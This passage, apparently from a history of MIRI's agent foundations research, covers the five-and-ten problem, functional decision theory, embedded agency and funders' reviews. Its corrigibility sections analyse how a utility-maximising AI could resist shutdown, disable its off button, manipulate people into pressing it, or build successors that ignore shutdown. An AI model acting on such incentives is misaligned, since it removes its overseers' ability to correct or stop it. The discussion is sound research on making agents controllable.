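Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. To choose, it has to compare the outcomes of taking each. But an agent that is a computer program can know its own code, and the code determines which note it takes. The other option is then logically impossible, like a working calculator giving the wrong sum. MIRI's researchers called claims about what would follow from such an impossibility *logical counterfactuals*. Benya Fallenstein wrote a technical note on this example, known as the five-and-ten problem, in 2013.

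Demski and Garrabrant use a short program to show how the agent can go wrong. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since one would not expect a proof that the $5 is worth more. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, by an argument much like the one that makes FairBot cooperate with itself:

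1. Let *P* be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".
2. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. The first half of *P* is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves *P*.
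5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 would bring it nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The agent has made no logical mistake, and more thinking does not correct its bad choice, because a longer search produces it.

Agents that use probabilities have a related difficulty. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, its probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the formula for its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 becomes 0/0. A designer could make the agent slightly uncertain about its choice, since a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and change what it does. But the agent would then judge the $10 by what happens to agents with damaged circuits, and so avoid it.

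A better idea is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the consequences from experience. This works in many cases, but Demski and Garrabrant describe one where it does not. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject an agent that habitually steals but cannot foresee a rare, random theft, so the agent might profit from one. Random thefts therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it made stealing its policy.

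### Attempts to repair it

Theorists did find an agent that takes the $10. It looks first for a proof that some action brings the highest possible payoff, then the next highest, and acts on the first proof it finds. A spurious proof cannot mislead it here, because if it proved that taking the $5 brings $10, it would take the $5 and receive only $5. The proved statement would then be false, so a sound formal system never contains such a proof.

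The same agent also fails in a universe described in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action yields 5. Almost every mathematician thinks that arithmetic is consistent, so the first action looks better. But an agent that knows its own code can reason from the supposition that it takes this action to the conclusion that arithmetic is inconsistent, and so expect to get 0. The example counts against Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs could separate real consequences from spurious ones, but only for those who share the intuition that the inconsistency is not a real consequence of the action. At least one reader of a similar example initially found such a consequence quite natural.

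A sceptic could call the difficulty artificial. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames it on using the "if" of logic, which makes a statement true whenever its condition is false, instead of the "if" in "what if I had taken the $10?" This is plausible, but the second "if" still needs a formal account. Most of the accounts philosophers have given of what would have happened if a match had been struck do not apply when the condition contradicts mathematics.

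A later LessWrong post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, suggests that the agent should reason about a hypothetical agent that takes the other option, and keep its knowledge of itself out of the comparison. Its author was not sure whether the problem was still open. In the discussion, another researcher agreed that the method gets the $10 but thought it amounted to ordinary causal reasoning, which fails on the harder problems that had led people to proof-based agents. LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, still presents the problem as one of constructing a theory of logical counterfactuals.

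### What functional decision theory leaves out

MIRI's best-known work on decisions needs such a theory but does not provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function it computes. Anything else that computes or predicts the same function then changes with it.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the contents are already fixed and the extra $1,000 is free. An agent that follows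 functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, and assumes that the prediction would change to match. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the opaque box, and agents like it usually get the $1,000,000.

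Formally, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

E[ *V* | do( FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a* ) ]

where *V* is the value of the outcome, *P* the agent's probabilities, *x* what it has observed, and *G* a graph of what depends on what. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation: set one variable by hand, recompute everything that depends on it, and leave the rest alone. Here the agent sets the output of its own decision procedure.

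The theory therefore depends on the graph *G*. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the decision procedure to the prediction because the problem stipulates that the predictor is modelling the agent. A real-world agent would have to work out for itself what depends on its decision procedure. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for mathematical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares first try to define the theory without a graph, using an operator that updates beliefs to a scenario where a given mathematical sentence is true. They admit that it is unclear how to define this operator, so they take the graph as given. They call finding the graph "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

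They also claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they could construct. A problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it follows. They have no formal definition of fairness either, so nobody can yet prove or refute the general claim.

Kuhn's anomalies violate an expectation, and no expectation about choice is firmer than that a rational agent will take the $10. Here the theory breaks down on the easiest case. The repairs also resemble the successive versions of phlogiston theory, because each handles one example and fails on another. On this reading, theorists had learned that an ideal agent cannot treat its own choice as a fact about the world and still compare its options, so the ideal was at fault.

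There is also a strong case that this was an unsolved puzzle. Kuhn's puzzle-solvers assume that a solution exists, and agent foundations researchers had some reason to assume so here, because people take the $10 without difficulty even when they know in advance that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, the difficulty of finding their missing graph is "technical rather than philosophical". But human success is evidence only that good rules of thumb exist. The researchers also assumed that these rules approximate an exact theory, an assumption that critics attacked under the name "realism about rationality".

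The dates favour reading the five-and-ten problem as a puzzle within MIRI's programme. Fallenstein's note appeared more than a year before the agenda, and researchers put a theory of counterfactuals on the agenda because they already knew they lacked one. The problem may well be an anomaly for the decision theory that MIRI inherited from philosophers and economists, but it could not reduce confidence in MIRI's own programme, because the programme started from it.

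### An agent that does not mind its off switch

The agenda also asked for an agent that accepts correction, although almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ruled out simply penalising the agent for deceiving people, because a clever agent would then have a reason to search for deceptions that the programmers' definition misses. They compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

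They studied shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. The programmers have a utility function *U*<sub>N</sub> for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down. (A utility function scores outcomes, and the agent maximises its expected score.) They wanted to combine these into one function *U* that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
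2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone to press it.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The obvious method is to use *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 under *U*<sub>N</sub>, shutting down is worth 4 under *U*<sub>S</sub>, and the chance of a press is one half. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If disabling the button reduces its payoff by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, and it therefore disables the button. If shutting down is worth 16 instead, the agent expects 13 by doing nothing and gets 16 by making sure of a press, so it tries to get itself shut down. If it cannot reach the button, it may do something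 alarming so that the programmers press it.

Both problems disappear in this example if shutdown is also worth 10, but it is hard to keep the two values equal while the agent acts and learns. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had proposed a way to do this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a machine if it turned on humanity. A clever machine would take control of the detonator or the person, so he wanted a machine that was indifferent to whether the detonator went off.

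Soares and colleagues wrote a version of his idea for an agent that takes one action *a*₁, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If nobody has, its utility is *U*<sub>N</sub>. If somebody has, it is *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*₁), where

*f*(*a*₁) = E[ *U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*₁ ] − E[ *U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*₁ ]

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The correction does not depend on the agent's final action, so after a press the agent still takes the action with the highest *U*<sub>S</sub>, which is to shut down. Before a press, it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. In the example above, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

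### Where utility indifference fails

A second example exposes a serious flaw. A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the correction term guarantees it the same amount if the button is pressed. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

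The agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it treats a plan to press the button after bad news as a way of preventing the bad news. This breaks the third requirement. By the same reasoning, the agent has an incentive to remove any existing mechanism that would press the button after good news, which breaks the second. Soares and colleagues thought they might repair both failures by having the agent use counterfactuals in place of conditional probabilities, but counterfactuals were another part of the agenda where researchers were stuck.

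The fourth requirement fails more completely. An agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site could, with a little extra work, make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. Runaway machinery may be a disaster under *U*<sub>S</sub>, but the correction term cancels that loss exactly, so the agent will not make even the slightest effort to avoid it. Soares and colleagues thought this failure was harder to fix because the correction term is central to the method. They also saw a conflict between the fourth requirement and the fifth, because an agent that acts exactly like a *U*<sub>N</sub>-maximiser until someone presses the button has no reason to prepare for a press.

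Armstrong's own version avoided the problem with successors, but his agents could take bad gambles and acted as if they had false beliefs. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution yet existed and that one might require "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely".

### Later proposals

Later researchers defined more exactly when indifference helps. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines it in an assistance game, where the machine learns what a person wants. In a naive version, the machine's reward for shutting down equals the reward it expects once it reaches the point where someone can press the button. The machine may still have an incentive to avoid reaching that point, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference ensures a weak form of obedience and benefits the user under certain conditions. The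 person must remain vigilant and keep the ability to shut down the agent and any subagents, the agent must consider every possible instruction, and caution must have no downside. These conditions assume much of what the fourth requirement was meant to secure, and *Human Control* still lists incorrigible subagents as a limitation. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also identifies the fourth requirement as the one the 2015 designs provably fail.

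A different proposal is to make shutdown the agent's goal. An agent with this goal that can reach its own switch will press it, so if it escapes human control, it shuts down without harming anyone. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends this idea as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. Goldstein considers this a real challenge but less serious than they supposed.

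The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which assumptions about rationality make the shutdown problem hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of his theorems, from 2024. Its six assumptions include that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*), that it plans by reasoning backwards from the last choice, and that it does not care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, apart from the consequences. Such an agent decides whether to interfere with the button by comparing the prospects that follow from each choice. If it thinks it can do more good by staying on, as many agents would, it tries to prevent shutdown.

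The theorem does not apply if programmers drop its last assumption and build an agent that objects to tampering in itself. But they then have to define tampering, which raises the same problem that penalties did.

Thornley would give up *completeness*, the assumption that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Given two plans that both end on Friday, it picks the better one. It has no preference between ending on Friday and ending on Monday, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would choose Monday if offered a dollar to do so. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so the chance to do a little more good by running longer would give it no reason to resist shutdown.

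Decision theorists object that an agent with gaps in its preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off than it started. Defenders answer that it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It is also unclear whether Thornley's agent would make its successors easy to stop. If it has no preference about when it stops, it has no obvious reason to spend resources on this.

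Work on incomplete preferences continues. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to an assistance game and treats it as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. The paper defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that can be switched off safely, neither prevents nor forces shutdown, and otherwise works effectively. This definition omits the requirement about successors, which is the one the 2015 construction failed most completely.

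### Was corrigibility an anomaly?

Soares and colleagues themselves gave critics their best argument. They wrote that failure to produce corrigible agents seems "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". They also reported that their own attempts had failed, and suggested that the cause might be utility maximisation, the standard account of what an ideal agent does. If utility maximisation reliably leads to agents that resist correction, a critic could reasonably conclude that ideal agents are the wrong model for a safe machine.

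But the failure was unsurprising. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal-directed agent would protect its goals, and Soares and colleagues cited him for it. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* similarly presents the 2015 results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, with no special ideas about agents. Because the theory had predicted the trouble, it was not an anomaly in Kuhn's sense. The results made a particular kind of agent look undesirable, but they did not show that theorists had described it wrongly.

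A puzzle can also discredit a paradigm if good researchers fail at it often enough. By 2018 there had been few serious attempts at the corrigibility puzzle, and the researchers who posed it called the field "ripe for study". Most of the later proposals discussed here came after ChatGPT. If repeated failure has turned corrigibility into an anomaly since 2018, that happened too late to explain the turn to prosaic alignment.

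### Agents inside their world

In late 2018, Demski and Garrabrant published a series of illustrated posts, later collected as the 2019 paper *Embedded Agency*, which traced many of these difficulties to one source: the agent is part of the world it is trying to change. The posts contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never needs to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is smaller than her world, made of the same parts as everything else in it, and able to alter herself.

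The admired models from Section 1 describe agents like Alexei. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Emmy cannot store a complete and accurate description of her world, since it would have to include her own mind in full detail. This undermines ordinary Bayesian learning, where the reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and gradually shifts its confidence towards the true one. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the learner keeps shifting between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

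A Bayesian learner never predicts much worse than the best hypothesis on its list, even when the true environment is not on the list. If the best hypothesis started with a weight of 1/8, the learner's total extra loss is at most 3 bits. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and the known proofs that AIXI also acts well assume that the true environment is on its list.

Updateless decision theory also runs into trouble when an agent is too small to model its whole world. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows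 her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before the draw, so it never shows its card. But choosing that policy requires foreseeing every possible situation, and Emmy will meet some she never imagined.

Emmy may also build a helper. If she gives it a measurable goal that only approximates what she wants, a strong optimiser tends to exploit the difference. Jessica Taylor proposed a milder optimiser, the *quantilizer*, which starts from a range of actions that people trust on average and picks at random from the top fraction *f*, as ranked by the goal. If the average error over that range is at most *c*, the expected error of the chosen action is at most *c*/*f*, so picking from the top 1% can multiply the error by at most 100. The bound is useful, but nobody knows where the trusted range would come from, and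 nothing in the design leads a quantilizer to make its successors quantilizers too.

Emmy faces another limit if she finds her helper by searching through many possible programs. Suppose a safe program always prints 1, and printing 0 even once is a catastrophe. Some unsafe programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0. Among programs of length *L* that eventually print 0, the longest delay grows faster than any computable function of *L*. So if Emmy cannot understand the code, no testing schedule she could compute is long enough for programs of every length.

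### A reorganised list

Demski and Garrabrant called their research directions "largely a refactoring" of the problems in the 2014 agenda, meaning a reorganisation without a change of substance. They grouped the problems under four headings: decision theory, world-models, delegation to successors, and conflict between an agent's parts. The last received more attention than it had in 2014, partly because of new work on machine-learning systems that might develop goals of their own during training.

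The case for a crisis looks strongest here. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that "we seem to be working with the wrong basic concepts", because the usual ideas about agency do not carry over to agents that are part of their world. They sound like practitioners who have lost faith in a framework. They also traced separate failures to a common cause, so a defender could no longer treat each as an isolated puzzle. And they now presented the work as an intellectual puzzle in its own right, whereas the agenda had presented it as useful for aligning AI. A suspicious reader might think they were backing away from a promise they could not keep.

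They gave a different reason for the new presentation. Readers kept looking for a direct link between each problem and a particular way that an AI might fail, which they had never intended. They also defended the study of models that nobody could run, as the 2014 agenda had done with the example of Shannon's chess player. This approach had solved some problems on the list. Classical game theory had struggled to describe players who learn about one another from scratch, because each has to model the other's model of it. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, and answer at random where a definite reply would create a paradox. Taylor, Fallenstein and Jan Leike used them in 2016 to solve the game theory problem formally, though only for agents with unlimited computing power.

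The doubt about basic concepts also predated 2018. Soares and Fallenstein had faulted Solomonoff's predictor on the same ground in 2014. The concepts Demski and Garrabrant rejected belonged to the standard theory of rational agency. They still thought a better theory was possible, and AIXI remained their example of what it should be like. They wrote that they felt they really understood how Alexei works and wanted to understand Emmy in the same way.

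## Outside reviews and the rival approach, 2016 to 2018

Several researchers outside MIRI doubted that finding a theory of agents like Emmy would make AI safer. The fullest record of their doubts comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that was deciding in 2016 how much money to give MIRI. Its staff found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, so they organised a review.

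### The 2016 reviews

MIRI sent the foundation five results from its agent foundations agenda, all from the previous eighteen months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with programs that reason about programs like themselves. The foundation recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and also asked four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, to review the work. One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, and only they reviewed it.

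The sample was not quite MIRI's best work. The foundation had asked for results by newer staff, partly because Christiano had collaborated on some of the older ones. The sample also left out the work on reflective oracles, which Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, expected to impress reviewers more than any of the four written papers.

The outside reviewers had to judge whether the mathematics was new and correct, how long another researcher would need to get similar results, and what could be learned from it about reasoning well when one cannot deduce everything. The advisors had to judge whether MIRI was working on a real obstacle to safe AI, how much a paper helped to remove that obstacle, and how promising the work was compared with other safety research.

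The foundation published the reviews of three papers, and the reviews vary a great deal. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had programmed a proof assistant, software for checking mathematical proofs, to reason about proofs in its own logic. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer calls this "an important milestone" and estimates that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

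A paper on predicting computations whose results arrive after longer and longer delays got much worse reviews. One reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks, but found gaps in the main proof and considered it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question was how to reason without enough of it.

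The third paper, "Inductive Coherence", gave a way to assign mathematical sentences probabilities that improve over time. A reviewer who was working on a similar problem asked why anyone should want the properties it guaranteed. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could tell, at any given moment, how close a probability was to its final value. Logical induction has the same weakness.

The advisors raised a different objection, which would have applied even if the mathematics had been perfect. One pointed out that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is suitably uncertain, and that a system that would eventually reason perfectly could be dangerous if it had to act before then. This advisor preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Another advisor admired the proof-assistant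 paper but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research, because practical systems would probably use rules of thumb rather than proofs.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, about as much as a bright, unsupervised graduate student might make in one to three years. It also judged that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund, though it called this judgment "particularly tentative". Its advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered.

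### What MIRI made of the verdict

Soares had predicted much of this. Before the reviews, he estimated a 20% chance that the outside reviewers would rate "Inductive Coherence" as good, and an 8% chance for the paper on delays. His 10% estimate for the proof-assistant paper was too pessimistic.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) conceded that neither of the two weaker papers was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in them because one respected the logical relations between claims, the other learned from statistical patterns, and the simple methods for doing each did not fit together. Attempts to combine the two approaches had led to logical induction. Soares also accepted that the proof of the main theorem on delays was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

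More surprisingly, Soares agreed with an advisor that probabilistic reasoners would probably not have the same trouble trusting themselves as theorem-provers do. Humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. He also agreed that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought he differed from the advisors mainly on how hard it would be to align a system without that understanding, and on whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

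The quality of MIRI's theorems could not settle either question. Soares had good reason to care about a better theory of logical uncertainty because he hoped to influence how people would build advanced AI, while a reviewer who expected deep learning to produce it regardless of MIRI's efforts had little reason to.

In comments that Soares attached to his reply, Yudkowsky said he measured progress mainly by conceptual clarity. Armstrong's first proposal for making an agent indifferent to its off switch had "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky counted it as considerable progress because it showed later researchers exactly what they had to fix. He expected techniques that worked in a real AI to have very simple cores, and took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI's researchers were still "flailing around". This is a reasonable way to think about an immature subject, but it makes a Kuhnian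 crisis hard to reach because a failed proposal can count as progress.

Soares set himself a test he could fail. When MIRI (2016) answered questions online that October, he recalled naming five big open problems the year before. He said he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if it had produced nothing of the calibre of logical induction within five years. He thought logical induction was serious progress on two of the five problems, and maybe on a third. He also said it was not a tool for aligning AI systems directly, and that it hardly changed his plans because they already assumed MIRI's methods would work.

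At the same session he described two things that might make him leave MIRI. One was learning that its research path was doomed and that its researchers' skills were not worth redirecting. The other was becoming convinced that universities and companies would do the important safety research without MIRI, which would make MIRI matter less even if its theory were sound. As of October 2016, he reported no loss of confidence for either reason.

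In 2017 Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had found no comparable researcher so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support for MIRI sooner than planned, largely because of this review and because it had by then made more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. Its staff now felt much surer that MIRI's research had some real chance of being extremely valuable, though most of the advice they received still left them sceptical that it would be.

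### Dewey's case against relying on basic science

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, assessed the part of MIRI's agenda that deals with how an agent should reason and decide, including logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors. Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda. His assessment did not cover corrigibility or the learning of human values, which he had a higher opinion of and which Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley had begun to study.

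He set out the strongest case for MIRI's work that he could find:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to understand what they are doing, and should begin with such an account.

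This is an argument for basic science. Dewey noted that researchers who followed a feeling of deep confusion, such as Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein and Turing, found important truths that nobody could have predicted. He agreed with MIRI that Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave.

He doubted that better versions would help, because he could find no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI was the closest example of what MIRI wanted, and it did not seem to have been useful in this way, though two accomplished researchers told him it inspired their work. A faithful approximation of an ideal reasoner might also need too much computing power to run. Even if researchers could describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's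 predictor, they might not learn from this how the network would fail.

Dewey also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would support it. He recognised a weakness in this argument, because few philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory, yet he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy. He attributed their lack of interest to social factors and poor communication. But he had an independent reason to think well of the decision theory, based mostly on conversations with philosophers who had studied it closely, and he had nothing comparable for the rest of MIRI's work.

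He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance if they did a reasonable amount. He thought this justified some support, and that MIRI was already about the right size.

In reply, Soares changed the third step. He did not expect every small flaw to cause a catastrophe, and thought a seriously flawed system would most likely fail to work. He worried about decisions that look small when designers make them but become very hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes.

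Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and Pearl's work on causation, better examples of useful theory. The usefulness of Bayes's and Pearl's work suggested to him that AI is the kind of problem that basic theory can help with.

Dewey was not satisfied. Soares had written that MIRI often focused on failures that are easy to foresee, but his example, logical uncertainty, did not match any particular failure. Soares answered that a theory could help with many foreseeable failures at once by improving general understanding of AI. This is plausible, but it gives an outsider very little to check. Dewey's argument from the lack of applications also has a weakness, since he acknowledged that few people had tried.

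### Christiano's alternative

Dewey was more optimistic about Christiano's approach. Prosaic alignment takes its name from Christiano's 2016 argument that people might build "prosaic" human-level AI, which would not reveal anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argued that nobody would know how to align such AI, and that building it might not make the problem any easier. Researchers therefore could not count on a later breakthrough to solve the problem, and they already had a rough idea of the systems they would have to align. Christiano concluded that aligning prosaic AI should be a priority, though he did not claim that advanced AI would certainly take this form.

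His proposed solution was to train a system to reason in ways that people approve of. Since people cannot judge work that is too hard for them, he suggested a process called *capability amplification*:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone.
2. The person splits it into easier questions and gives these to copies of an AI assistant.
3. The person combines the assistants' answers, and the whole group can now answer harder questions than any one member.
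4. Programmers train a new assistant to give the answers that the group would give.
5. The process starts again with the better assistant.

If people approve of every step, a harmful plan would have to consist only of steps they approved of. Christiano also argued that a system does not need a perfect understanding of what people want. Even a very rough understanding is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed, and users can later correct a system that asks them what to do and does not manipulate them.

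Christiano also had a more modest goal than MIRI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he describes MIRI's idea of success as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano often reasoned as though training a system to do something produced a system that does exactly that. He expected training to produce systems that mostly do it but have many strange flaws, and he saw no reason to think a large system built from them would be safe. Dewey's readers also objected that if people forbid their AI to use techniques they cannot understand, it may lose to a rival that uses them freely.

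Christiano replied that MIRI would run into many of the same problems. A logical inductor may generalise badly for much the same reasons that a neural network is unreliable, and MIRI too would have to divide thinking into small steps without losing what made it safe. He thought that a solution to agent foundations would also solve capability amplification. Another participant disagreed, arguing that an ideal agent's procedure might begin with its utility function, which a person answering questions does not have.

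### How developed was the rival?

In Kuhn's account, a rival must be ready to replace the old paradigm, and in 2017 Christiano's proposal hardly was. A commenter on Dewey's assessment complained that the proposal looked better than MIRI's work only because it had received far less scrutiny. It had been discussed online at most a tenth as much, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer critics. Christiano replied that his proposal was also much more concrete, since he was already writing code that people could criticise.

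By the end of 2018, prosaic alignment researchers had a few demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short video clips looked more like one. The training required less than an hour of human time and no written definition of a backflip. OpenAI researchers tested capability amplification on small algorithmic puzzles, with a program standing in for a human. They also used pictures of handwritten digits to test a related idea, in which two AI systems debate in front of a judge. None of these experiments showed that people could supervise a system much more capable than themselves.

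Prosaic alignment was better established as a community. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and included all four advisors who judged MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year.

Some of Dewey's readers suspected bias. They noted that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, that two worked at OpenAI, which the foundation also funded, and that the foundation had apparently consulted no one from MIRI's side. The complaint is fair, but it is weakest against Christiano. He had begun with MIRI's approach, and Open Philanthropy reported that he tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

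Lavoisier's theory of burning explained the weight gain that had troubled phlogiston chemists, but by 2018 Christiano and his colleagues had not solved the problems on which MIRI was stuck. These included how an agent should think about the $5 note it will not take, and how a theorem-prover could trust its successor. Christiano and his colleagues thought they could make progress on alignment without solving these problems, and they had given researchers something else to work on.

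### MIRI's own machine-learning agenda

MIRI had meanwhile tried to do both kinds of work. It announced its machine-learning programme in May 2016 (MIRI 2016) and published the agenda two months later. In a talk that year, later published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI presented the programme as preparation for the plausible case in which advanced AI has much in common with existing machine-learning systems.

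Taylor, who led the new programme, gave several reasons for it. Machine-learning systems are concrete, which makes them easier to think about. If advanced AI arrived soon, people would have done less safety research by then, so that scenario was more neglected. MIRI's early work could also give other researchers something to build on. Taylor et al. wanted solutions that would still work for much more capable systems, and considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering a particular fact.

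Soares presented the second agenda as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that Taylor was the only person at MIRI with much hands-on machine learning experience, and doubted that MIRI had an advantage over other groups in this area. It could not assess the new research because there was hardly any yet.

The agenda lapsed in 2017, most likely because it lost its researchers. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left MIRI that year, and Andrew Critch, who had also worked on the agenda, moved to Russell's centre at Berkeley. By then MIRI was putting its effort into the 2017 research directions. The agenda ended too early for anyone to say whether its ideas would have worked. Its end is not evidence against the agent foundations agenda, which continued.

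### Realism about rationality

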